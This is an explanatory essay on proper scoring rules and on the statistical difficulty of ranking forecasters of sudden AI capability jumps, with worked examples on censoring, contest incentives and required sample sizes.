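# Can forecasters of sudden AI capability jumps be ranked before a jump occurs? Proper scoring rules and rare extreme events

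## Scoring rules, rankings and what counts as a capability jump

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Meteorologists developed the first such rules to grade forecasts of rain, and forecasting websites now use them to rank their members. These rules work well when outcomes arrive every day. They are harder to apply to a sudden, very large jump in what AI systems can do. Suppose that on 1 January one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of such a jump before the end of the year, and another gives 20%. The year passes without a jump, and someone asks which forecaster is better.

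Gaps this wide occur among real forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with a group of experts' estimates for an AI-related catastrophe, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These estimates concern different events and periods, so no single outcome could be used to score them against each other. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) points out that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. The two forecasters in the example do at least share a question, but "a very large jump" is far too vague to score.

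### The Brier score and the log score

For a yes-or-no event, a probability forecast is a single number p between 0 and 1. Code the outcome x as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then

Brier score = −(p − x)²

The score runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to −1, for one who was certain and wrong. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry. Because of the minus sign, higher scores are better. Many papers drop the sign and treat the result as a penalty, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a recent review of the field.

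The score goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. He complained that the grading systems of his day tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. (He added the squared gap for rain to the squared gap for no rain and counted the sum as a penalty, so his figures are twice as large as the ones here and have the opposite sign.) The forecaster averaged about −0.095. Someone who said 30% every time would have averaged −0.21, but would have needed to know in advance how often it would rain. Someone who said 20% every time, based on climate records, would have averaged −0.22. The forecaster scored better than both by telling wet days from dry ones.

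The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Its best value is 0, and it has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast afterwards. A 70% forecast of rain scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't.

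### Why honesty maximises the expected score

Call the true probability of the event q. A forecaster who states p gets the "yes" score with probability q and the "no" score with probability 1 − q, so the expected Brier score is

E(p) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

Differentiating with respect to p gives

dE/dp = 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p = 2(q − p)

The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score has a single peak at p = q. Multiplying out the brackets gives E(p) = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. A wrong forecast lowers the expected score by (p − q)², the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities.

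The log score works the same way. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with the derivative

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

which again changes sign only at p = q. Statisticians call a rule proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The argument also works if q stands for what the forecaster believes, since a forecaster who wants a high score then has no reason to state anything else.

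Some natural-looking rules fail this test. The linear score is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which is p for a yes and 1 − p for a no. Its expected value is (1 − q) + p(2q − 1), which falls as p rises whenever q is below one half. A forecaster who believes in a 20% chance of a jump would therefore do best by saying 0%, and so would one who believes in a 5% chance. For rare events, the linear score would hide the differences of opinion that matter. Gneiting and Raftery show the same failure for forecasts of continuous quantities. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a "parimutuel gambling score", in which each forecast works like a bet against the others. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that this score is improper in general, with a bias whose direction depends on which other forecasts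 take part.

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they share a geometry that McCarthy described in 1956 and Savage in 1971, and that Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous. Any convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, with slope G′, defines a proper rule. A forecaster who states p gets G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) for a yes and G(p) − pG′(p) for a no. If the probability of a yes is q, the expected score is G(p) + (q − p)G′(p), which is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the forecaster cannot do better than to state q. The curve −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score.

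All these rules rank the true probability first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules may rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. In the opening example, the forecaster who said 0.1% does better on average under the Brier score than the one who said 20% if the true probability of a jump is below 10.05%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Under the log score, the dividing line is about 4.0%. If the true probability were 7%, the Brier score would on average favour the forecaster who said 0.1%, and the log score the one who said 20%. They disagree because the Brier score depends on differences between probabilities and the log score on their ratios, and 0.1% is seventy times too low.

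### Expected scores and obtained scores

The proof concerns the expected score, which is an average under a true probability that nobody knows. In practice, one ranks forecasters by averaging the scores they obtained from actual outcomes on the same questions and putting the highest average first. Propriety guarantees that the forecaster who states the true probabilities will rank first in the long run, but not in a short run. Serafini and colleagues warn that the score from any finite set of observations can be far from the expected score.

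Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% every day, independently of the day before. An honest forecaster says 30% each morning, and a rival says 0%. On the Brier score, the rival gains 0.09 on the honest forecaster on a dry day, and the honest forecaster gains 0.51 on the rival on a wet day, so the honest forecaster gains an average of 0.09 a day. Yet the rival has a 70% chance of leading after one day, about a 15% chance after ten days, and about a 3% chance after thirty.

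A question about whether a large AI jump will occur within the year provides one outcome to score per year. If no jump occurs, the forecaster who gave the lower probability scores higher under any strictly proper rule, whatever the true probability was.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Forecasters of AI progress often predict a quantity rather than a yes or no. A common choice is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time humans typically need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the forecast's median as 24 hours, its 20th percentile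 as around 15 hours and its 80th percentile as around 40 hours.

A forecast like this contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible threshold, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades them all. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of at most y, and let x be the actual result. Then

CRPS = −∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if the threshold y is at or above the result and 0 otherwise. Suppose the result were 27 hours. At the threshold of 24 hours, Cotra's forecast gave 50% to "at most 24", which turned out false, and the Brier score there is −0.25. At 40 hours the forecast gave 80% to "at most 40", which turned out true, for a score of −0.04. The CRPS adds up such scores along the whole axis. Matheson and Winkler developed the idea in 1976 in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Since each threshold has a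 proper score of its own, the sum is proper too. The result comes out in the units of the quantity, here hours, and for a forecaster who names a single number with certainty it shrinks to minus the absolute error.

When horizons are measured in hours, the stretch from 100 to 200 hours counts a hundred times as much as the stretch from 1 to 2 hours, but the two count equally when horizons are measured in doublings. Changing the units can therefore reverse the ranking of two forecasters who disagree mostly about very long horizons. The log score, applied to the probability density at the result, avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies both forecasters' densities by the same factor.

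### Turning "a sudden jump" into a question

A forecast can't be scored until someone has written a question with a definite answer. The simplest such question is whether a named measure will pass a threshold by a given date. For example, Cotra's distribution gave about a 20% chance of a 50% time horizon above 40 hours by the end of 2026.

Thresholds are less precise than they look. Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that contains all three of Cotra's percentiles. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 12-hour estimate could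 then be 5 or 28 hours. A usable question has to specify the set of tasks, whose estimate counts, and whether the central estimate is enough.

How rare it is to cross a threshold depends on when someone makes the forecast. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. On that forecast, a score above 90% before the end of 2026 would have been an extreme outcome. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

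A second way to word the question is to fix a trend and ask whether progress will depart from it by a stated amount. This is closer to what people mean by a jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) makes a similar comparison in retrospect, noting that very fast progress in 2025 might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August, whereas actual progress was only somewhat faster than before and included no very large jump. Choosing the trend is difficult because the horizon's doubling time has changed. The same post puts it at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's figure for its largely software-based tasks had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026.

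Start from the horizon of about five hours that the best model had in January 2026, and ask whether a rise to 100 hours within twelve months would be a jump:

| Doubling time taken as the trend | Growth in a year | Horizon expected after a year | How far 100 hours lies above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 3.3 times | 17 hours | 6.0 times |
| 185 days (2024) | 3.9 times | 20 hours | 5.1 times |
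| 135 days (2025) | 6.5 times | 33 hours | 3.1 times |
| 3.6 months (late 2026) | 10 times | 50 hours | 2.0 times |

If the question defines a jump as "three times above trend", 100 hours counts as one on the first three baselines but not on the last. Looser wordings allow a wider range of readings. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the summary of a pilot study, mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate fit into months. If "many years" means three, that progress multiplies the horizon by 37 with a doubling time of 210 days, and by about 1,000 with one of 3.6 months. A forecaster could give the 37-fold increase 5% and the 1,000-fold increase 0.1% while holding the same beliefs. Trend questions have one advantage because doubling times are more stable than levels, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

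Both forms of question depend on the scale of the measure they use. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning no unit that stands for the same amount of "better" everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Todd, for example, admits he had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as one from 10% to 20%. If Lewis is right, a forecast of "a very large jump in AI capability" is neither true nor false until someone names the measure, and two forecasters with different measures in mind may not disagree.

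The remaining option is to name an achievement, such as an AI system solving a Millennium Prize Problem. This removes the need for an axis, but someone still has to decide how much human help is allowed and who must accept the result. How rare the event is then depends on how many achievements are listed. If each of ten achievements has a 2% chance of happening within the year, the chance of at least one is 18% if they are independent, but only 2% if they all depend on the same breakthrough and so happen together or not at all. For AI, the chance is probably somewhere in between, because a single new model can produce several achievements at once. Forecasting that AI will reach a particular achievement is therefore different from forecasting that it will reach at least one of that kind, and a score for one forecast is weak evidence about the other.

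### Repeated events, unseen events and events that have since happened

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the literature has no unique definition of an extreme event, and they follow the common practice of treating observations in the tails of the underlying population as extreme. Earthquakes have such a population. Forecasters divide a region into cells of a tenth of a degree and state the probability of at least one earthquake in each cell over a period such as five years. Serafini and colleagues take 0.1% as a typical low value, close to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila just before the 2009 Italian earthquake. At 0.1% per cell, ten thousand cells produce about ten events, so scores can be averaged over repeated events even though an event in any one cell is rare.

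A jump that packs years of AI progress into months has no population of this sort, because it is a single event that nobody has yet seen. Asking about it every year adds questions, but so far every answer has been "no". The first "yes" might also change the world so much that the question no longer makes sense, which would leave only one event on record.

Events that forecasters once placed far out in the tail but that have since happened, such as a FrontierMath score above 90% in 2026, fall in between. Anyone who put a probability on such an event beforehand now has an obtained score with x = 1, whereas an uneventful year gives only scores with x = 0. These events are the nearest thing to a test of forecasts about extreme AI progress, but they are a selected sample, because whoever lists them knows what happened and can easily leave out equally startling events that forecasters thought unlikely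 and that never happened.

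## What the scores show before any jump has happened

In a year without a jump, any strictly proper scoring rule ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to a jump, lowest first, so anyone can rank them without computing a score.

### Why the lowest number leads

Write S(p, 1) for the score of a forecaster who stated p if the event happens, and S(p, 0) for the score if it does not. Take any strictly proper score and any two forecasts a and b, with a below b. If the true probability is a, then a has the higher expected score:

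a[S(a, 1) − S(b, 1)] + (1 − a)[S(a, 0) − S(b, 0)] > 0

If the true probability is b, then b has the higher expected score, so the same difference, now weighted by b, is negative:

b[S(a, 1) − S(b, 1)] + (1 − b)[S(a, 0) − S(b, 0)] < 0

Multiply the upper line by b and the lower line by a, and subtract. The terms for a "yes" cancel, which leaves

(b − a)[S(a, 0) − S(b, 0)] > 0

Since b is larger than a, S(a, 0) must be larger than S(b, 0), so the lower forecast always scores higher when the event does not happen. Cancelling the other pair of terms shows that the higher forecast always scores higher when the event happens.

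The true probability of a jump does not affect the ranking in a year without one. Anyone could therefore work out the ranking for such a year on 1 January by sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest, and a forecaster who says 0% comes first or ties for first. The same holds at every threshold that a measured quantity did not reach, so a score that counts only thresholds above the highest observed value also ranks the forecast with the thinnest upper tail first.

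If several years pass without a jump, the forecaster who gave the lower probability every time has the better score. If each forecaster gave the lower probability at some point, the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. For example, if one forecaster says 0% and then 9.5%, another says 5% both times, and no jump occurs, the first has the better log score but the worse Brier score.

### Three forecasters and a jump in year six

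Let three forecasters state the same probability every year: 0.1%, 2% and 20%. Their log scores add up as follows.

| Record | 0.1% a year | 2% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event-free year | −0.001 | −0.020 | −0.223 |
| Five event-free years | −0.005 | −0.101 | −1.116 |
| Five event-free years, then a jump in year six | −6.913 | −4.013 | −2.725 |

The jump reverses the ranking. The 0.1% forecaster loses 6.9 points when it happens, nearly 1,400 times what that forecaster lost in the previous five years. The ranking also reverses under the Brier score, with totals of −0.998, −0.962 and −0.840.

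A later jump would not always put the 20% forecaster ahead. Under the log score, the 2% forecaster gains 0.203 on the 20% forecaster in each event-free year and loses 2.303 when the jump comes, so twelve event-free years would keep the 2% forecaster ahead even after a jump. Under the Brier score, nine would be enough. If the jump came after exactly ten, the 20% forecaster would be ahead under the log score and the 2% forecaster under the Brier score. One jump in eleven years is a rate of about 9%, which is closer to 2% in percentage points but closer to 20% as a ratio.

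### How much evidence silence provides

The order of the scores in an event-free window is known in advance, but the size of the gaps is informative. Serafini and colleagues write the difference between two forecasters' log scores on one question as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the forecasters gave to the outcome. Adding these differences over the years and exponentiating the sum gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole record was under one forecaster's probabilities than under the other's. The years need not be independent, as long as each forecast is for the coming year given everything that has happened so far.

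After five years without a jump, the record is 2.8 times more probable under the 2% forecast than under the 20% forecast, but only 1.1 times more probable under the 0.1% forecast than under the 2% forecast. After the jump in year six, the full record is 3.6 times more probable under the 20% forecast than under the 2% forecast, and 66 times more probable than under the 0.1% forecast.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that either of two forecasters is equally likely to have the right numbers. A likelihood ratio of 20 would make that observer about 95% confident in one of them. For yearly forecasts a and b, with a below b, the number of event-free years needed to reach it is

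n = ln 20 / ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

which is roughly 3/(b − a) when both are small. Between 2% and 20% it takes about 15 years, and between 0.1% and 2% about 156. Silence can thus discredit a high forecast within a working life, but it hardly separates low ones. Even a rival who says 0% gains only a factor of 1.02 a year on someone who says 2%. And a single jump would cancel the whole 156 years, because 2% is twenty times 0.1%.

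Asking forecasters more often does not make it possible to rank them sooner. A 20% chance per year corresponds to about 1.84% per month, and twelve event-free months at that rate have the same total log score as one event-free year at 20%. The Brier penalty, however, falls from 0.04 for the yearly question to a total of 0.004 for the twelve monthly ones, so a platform that splits its questions into shorter periods reduces the penalty for the same mistaken belief by a factor of ten.

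The absence of events is far stronger evidence when it covers many separate places. Serafini and colleagues compare two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. The forecasts imply about ten and about three earthquakes, and the researchers' test favors the lower one if there are none or only one. If the cells are independent, no earthquakes at all would be about 790 times more probable under the lower forecast. Forecasters of an AI jump get only one outcome a year, so their errors can't show up as quickly.

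### Forecasts of the date of a jump

A constant yearly probability is a crude way to describe beliefs about AI. Someone may think a jump is very unlikely this year but likely in the 2030s, and would express this as a distribution over dates. That distribution is hard to score because there is not yet a jump date to compare it with.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that these patients will die later, but not when. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain right-censoring, which means that an observer knows only that an event happens after some date. A jump that has not happened by today is right-censored at today's date.

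Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster gives to a jump by time t, let f(t) be the corresponding density, and let c be the day of evaluation. The censored log score is

ln f(t) if the jump happened at a time t up to c

ln[1 − F(c)] if it has not happened by c

A forecaster who says 2% a year assigns a probability of 0.98⁵ to a wait of more than five years, so the score from the second line is −0.101, as in the table above. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a version of this in practice, described in its *Scores FAQ*. When the answer to a numerical question lies above the permitted range, the site scores the forecast as a yes-or-no forecast, using the probability the forecaster assigned outside the range.

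The censored log score is proper because it is the ordinary log score on a shorter list of outcomes, which consists of each date up to the evaluation date c and "later than c". Rindt and colleagues prove this for a fixed c and then average over the values c might take. The averaging is valid only if c gives no information about the event date beyond what the forecasters already know. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves strict propriety when the event date and c are independent and continuous and the distributions meet some regularity conditions.

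A cutoff date fixed in advance, such as 31 December, satisfies the independence condition, but one that depends on AI progress may not. Suppose evaluators retire a benchmark whenever new models approach its maximum score, and a jump is most likely at those times. The record then stops shortly before the jumps it was meant to cover, and forecasters who gave low probabilities look better than they should.

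Scoring only the forecasts whose events have happened avoids censoring, but it can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show this with simulated data in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They generated failure times for 10,000 products, together with several forecasters whose quality they knew. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster with the best information and the correct distribution had a mean CRPS of −0.315. A rival with the same information who systematically expected failures too early scored −0.237 and so ranked higher. The scores left out the products that were still working, which were the evidence against the rival.

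A similar fault affects the survival-CRPS, an earlier attempt to adapt the CRPS to censored data. If an event happens before c, this score counts errors at all later dates, including those after c. If the event does not happen, it counts errors only up to c. Probability placed after c therefore costs something in one case and earns nothing in the other, and Rindt and colleagues note that the best response is to state that the event is certain to have happened by c. Taggart and colleagues recommend a CRPS that stops at c in both cases:

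−∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

This version ranked the best forecaster first with the cut at either 6 or 12 months, but the order of the others still depended on the cut. One forecaster had good information but systematically expected products to last too long, while another had less information and used it correctly. The 6-month score ranked the biased forecaster higher, and the 12-month score reversed that order.

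### What happens after today stays untested

Suppose two forecasters each gave a 10% probability to a jump by today. One placed the other 90% on a jump within the next twelve months, and the other placed it on a jump after 2100 or never. Although they disagree sharply about the future, both have a censored log score of ln 0.9, or −0.105, because no jump has happened yet. If they spread the first 10% over past dates in the same way, their scores would also have been equal had a jump occurred by today.

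No proper score can be expected to rank forecast A above forecast B if both give the same probability to everything that anyone could have observed by today. If a score gave A the higher expected value, a forecaster who believed B would do better by stating A, and the score would not be proper. Expected scores must therefore be equal for any two forecasts that agree up to the evaluation date. Taggart and colleagues call scores of this kind "strictly locally proper", because they test a forecast only on the period before that date. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, prove the corresponding result for random evaluation dates, that even equal expected scores show agreement only up to times that the evaluation has some chance of reaching.

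Many people summarise their views on AI by a median date. Taggart and colleagues show that medians can be scored fairly under censoring if any date beyond c is replaced with c. When c is today, however, medians of 2030 and 2090 both become today's date and receive the same perfect score until 2030 arrives. For mean dates, they prove that under general conditions no scoring method makes honesty strictly the best strategy, because the mean depends on how far away the unseen dates are.

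### Prizes for first place

So far the forecasters have stated what they believe. They have reason to do so if their reward rises in proportion to their score, but most forecasting contests reward rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that awarded the title of superforecaster to its top 2%.

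A prize for first place can encourage forecasters to misreport their probability of a rare event. In a one-year contest with a single question and the same three forecasters, the 0.1% forecaster wins if there is no jump, and the 20% forecaster wins if there is one. Even if 2% is exactly right, the 2% forecaster cannot win under any strictly proper score, but would have a 98% chance of winning by saying 0% instead.

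The others can reason the same way, so the forecasts fall towards zero. In a large contest, the incentive eventually reverses. If a hundred contestants all say 0% and ties are broken at random, each has a 1% chance of the prize. A contestant who believes there is a 2% chance of a jump can double their chance of winning by stating anything above zero, and the next one to try this has to state a higher number. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue more generally that a surprising prediction can win because, if it comes true, few others will have made it. They also simulated tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions in which the top five places counted. Skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% did best, and skilled forecasters who stayed honest came last of the four groups, behind unskilled ones who got lucky.

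More questions reduce the role of luck, but they don't always lead contestants to report their true beliefs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rest know nothing and say 50%. If there are at least 32 events and the likelier outcome of each has a true probability of 90%, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by saying 70% than by staying close to 90%. Someone that far ahead can lose only through bad luck, and moderate forecasts make the final score less variable. Contestants who are behind make their forecasts more extreme instead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes how those in second or third place near the end of a tournament would turn a 55% forecast into 100%. The distortion therefore depends on a contestant's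 position as well as their beliefs, so a reader who sees only the published probabilities can't easily correct for it.

Forecasters in a long contest also have little reason to take care over a single question about a jump. A forecaster who thinks a jump has a 2% chance but reports 0% loses only 0.0004 in expected Brier score. Under the log score, the penalty for reporting 0% is infinite, but only if the jump happens while the forecaster is still being scored.

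Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner makes honesty strictly best in every situation. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score scaled to run from 0 to 1, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

Each forecaster's chance of winning the lottery rises in step with their own score, so they maximise it by reporting honestly. If 1 is added to each Brier score to put it on this scale, the three forecasters in the example have chances of about 34.0%, 34.0% and 32.0% in a year without a jump. The lottery therefore makes them honest, but in such a year it awards the prize almost at random. A jump would shift the chances to 27%, 29% and 45%.

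Short careers, like prizes for rank, can reward forecasters for understating the chance of a jump. If the true chance is 2% a year, a forecaster who works for ten years has an 82% chance of never seeing one. In that case, someone who said 0% every year would finish at the top under any strictly proper scoring rule. An employer who promotes people on a five-year record would have a 90% chance of rewarding the same behaviour.

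### Questions that can close early only on a yes

A question such as "Will a jump happen before 2030?" can resolve to yes on any day, but to no only at the deadline. This asymmetry can push forecasts upwards. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem in the scoring of Good Judgment Open and related platforms, which averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time that a question stayed open. The first two weeks of a one-year question made up the whole average if the event happened at the end of them, but only 2/52 of it if the event never happened.

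Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and cannot happen later. A forecaster who states p for those two weeks and 0% afterwards has the expected score

−0.1(1 − p)² − 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The best p is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. In general, if q is the true probability and s is the share of the planned period that the early stretch covers, the best p is q/[q + (1 − q)s]. For a two-year question with a 1% chance on the first day, it is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case because they entered 1% as 1.) Dividing by the question's planned length, even when it closes early, makes the score proper again. According to Sempere and Lawsen, Metaculus already did this.

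Correct arithmetic does not make forecasters patient, however. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster's comment on a question about antitrust lawsuits: a yes would bring many points, while a no would probably take five years, by which time the forecaster would no longer care. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out the consequences. In the simplest case the event can only happen early, and the forecaster values a score received then w times as much as one received at the deadline. The best probability to state is then

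wq/(wq + 1 − q)

For small q, this is nearly w times the honest forecast. With w = 5, a belief of 2% becomes a forecast of 9.3%. For whole distributions scored by the CRPS, Hoga and Lehmann prove that an impatient forecaster does best by shifting probability towards earlier dates. By their formula, someone who thinks a jump is equally likely at any time in the next fifty years and discounts the future at 5% a year should give 43% to the first ten years instead of 20%.

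Among forecasts by 202 Metaculus users on questions with a fixed resolution date, events that happened 70% of the time had received forecasts of about 70%. On questions that could close early only on a yes, equally frequent events had received forecasts of 79%. The gap remained after comparing each user with themselves and balancing the two groups of questions by topic.

Impatience may not be the whole explanation. Producing the gap would take a weight of about 1.6 on early outcomes, which is high for forecasts with a median lead time of 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann point out that the error changes direction when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, and they consider a cognitive bias an implausible cause of that. The reversal does rule out a mere tendency to say yes. But users who expected too much change would show both patterns even if they ignored their points. The fitted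 gap also nearly vanishes for rarer events. Events that happened 10% of the time had received forecasts of about 14% on one kind of question and 15% on the other. For forecasts of 1% or less, the case for a large distortion is mainly theoretical.

Rank prizes in an event-free window and impatience on questions that close early thus push small probabilities in opposite directions, and which effect is stronger depends on when the rewards arrive. To fix this, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and give out no rewards before then. This works for points and money but not for reputation, because a public forecaster who gave a jump 20% would get the credit on the day it happened.

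## How many events a ranking needs

A window is any period that produces one yes-or-no outcome, such as a year in which a jump either happens or doesn't. A forecaster who leads after a few windows may have better probabilities or may just have been lucky. Luck matters less as outcomes accumulate, and standard statistical methods can estimate how many are needed to tell the difference.

### The mean and variance of a score difference

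Let two forecasters each state a constant probability, and let q be the true probability in every window. The first forecaster's score minus the second's can take only two values: D₁ if the event happens and D₀ if it doesn't. Serafini and colleagues write the difference as D₀ + x(D₁ − D₀), where x is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Since x has mean q and variance q(1 − q),

mean = D₀ + q(D₁ − D₀)

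variance = q(1 − q)(D₁ − D₀)²

Averaging over n independent windows leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by n. The next step is to choose two error rates. A common choice is to declare a winner only if a lead that large would arise less than 5% of the time between equally good forecasters, and to require that a forecaster who really is better passes this test 80% of the time. On a bell curve, these requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The mean must therefore be at least 2.486 standard deviations of the average, which gives

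n = 6.18 × variance / mean²

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this formula to plan a contest between AI forecasting agents on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It assumes even odds and a typical gap of 15 percentage points between the agent's forecast and the market's. Under these assumptions, an agent needs about 350 questions to show that its Brier score is better than the market's by an average of 0.02.

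Most forecasting contests are smaller than that. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, which its author won by an average of 0.002 per match. A convincing lead would have been about ten times as large, and the article concludes that the winner was probably lucky. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulated forecaster who knew every true probability was compared with others whose forecasts contained random errors. Over 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors had a better log score than the one who knew the true probabilities about 8% of the time, and one with errors half as large did about 24% of the time.

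### A 2% event

Suppose the true probability is 2% per window, and the two forecasters say 2% and 0.5%. Under the log score, the 2% forecaster outscores the other by ln 4, or 1.386, when the event happens and trails by 0.0152 when it doesn't. The mean advantage is 0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.0152 = 0.0128 per window, and the variance is 0.0385. The formula gives about 1,440 windows. With one window a year, that is about 1,440 years, and the true probability would have to stay at 2% throughout.

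Under the Brier score, the same forecaster gains 0.0296 when the event happens and loses 0.000375 when it doesn't. The mean gain is 0.000225, the variance is 0.0000176, and the number of windows needed rises to about 2,150. With constant forecasts, both scores depend only on how many events occurred, so neither contains more information than the other. The 2% forecaster finishes ahead if events occur in more than 1.08% of windows under the log score, and in more than 1.25% under the Brier score. The log score needs fewer windows because a true rate of 2% is easier to distinguish from 1.08% than from 1.25%.

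The table repeats the calculation for other rivals, with the better forecaster always stating the true 2%.

| Rival's forecast | Windows needed, log score | Windows needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,900 | 4,800 |
| 0.5% | 1,440 | 2,150 |
| 0.1% | 650 | 1,340 |
| 0% | 80 | 1,210 |

The last entry under the log score is based on the chance of at least one event, not on the formula. A single event gives a forecaster who said 0% a score of minus infinity, and the chance of at least one event in 80 windows is 80%.

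The number of events matters more than the number of windows. At 2%, 1,440 windows contain about 29 events on average. If the true probability were 0.2% and the rival said 0.05%, the ratio between the forecasts would be the same, and the comparison would again take about 29 events, but collecting them would take about 14,700 windows.

These figures are approximate, because the bell curve fits counts of rare events badly. An exact binomial calculation lowers the 1,440 windows to around 1,100. About 275 windows are enough if one assumes that one of the two forecasters is exactly right, which the larger figures do not assume. The test is then whether at least four events occur, which would happen less than 5% of the time at a rate of 0.5% and about 80% of the time at 2%.

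After 20 windows, the worse forecaster, who gives 0.5%, is probably ahead, because the lower forecast leads whenever there have been no events, and the chance of that is 67% (0.98²⁰). A single event is enough to put the 2% forecaster ahead through window 92. At that point the 0.5% forecaster leads only if there have been no events, which has a probability of 16%. One window later, the accumulated small gains outweigh a single event, and the probability that the 0.5% forecaster leads jumps to 44%. The ranking is therefore much less reliable after 93 windows than after 92, although the two records are almost the same.

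### When zero beats an honest overestimate

If the true chance of a jump is q, a forecast of p worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)². A forecast of zero worsens it by q², which is a smaller penalty whenever p is more than twice q. For example, if the true chance is 2%, someone who says a jump is impossible has a better expected Brier score than someone who says 5%.

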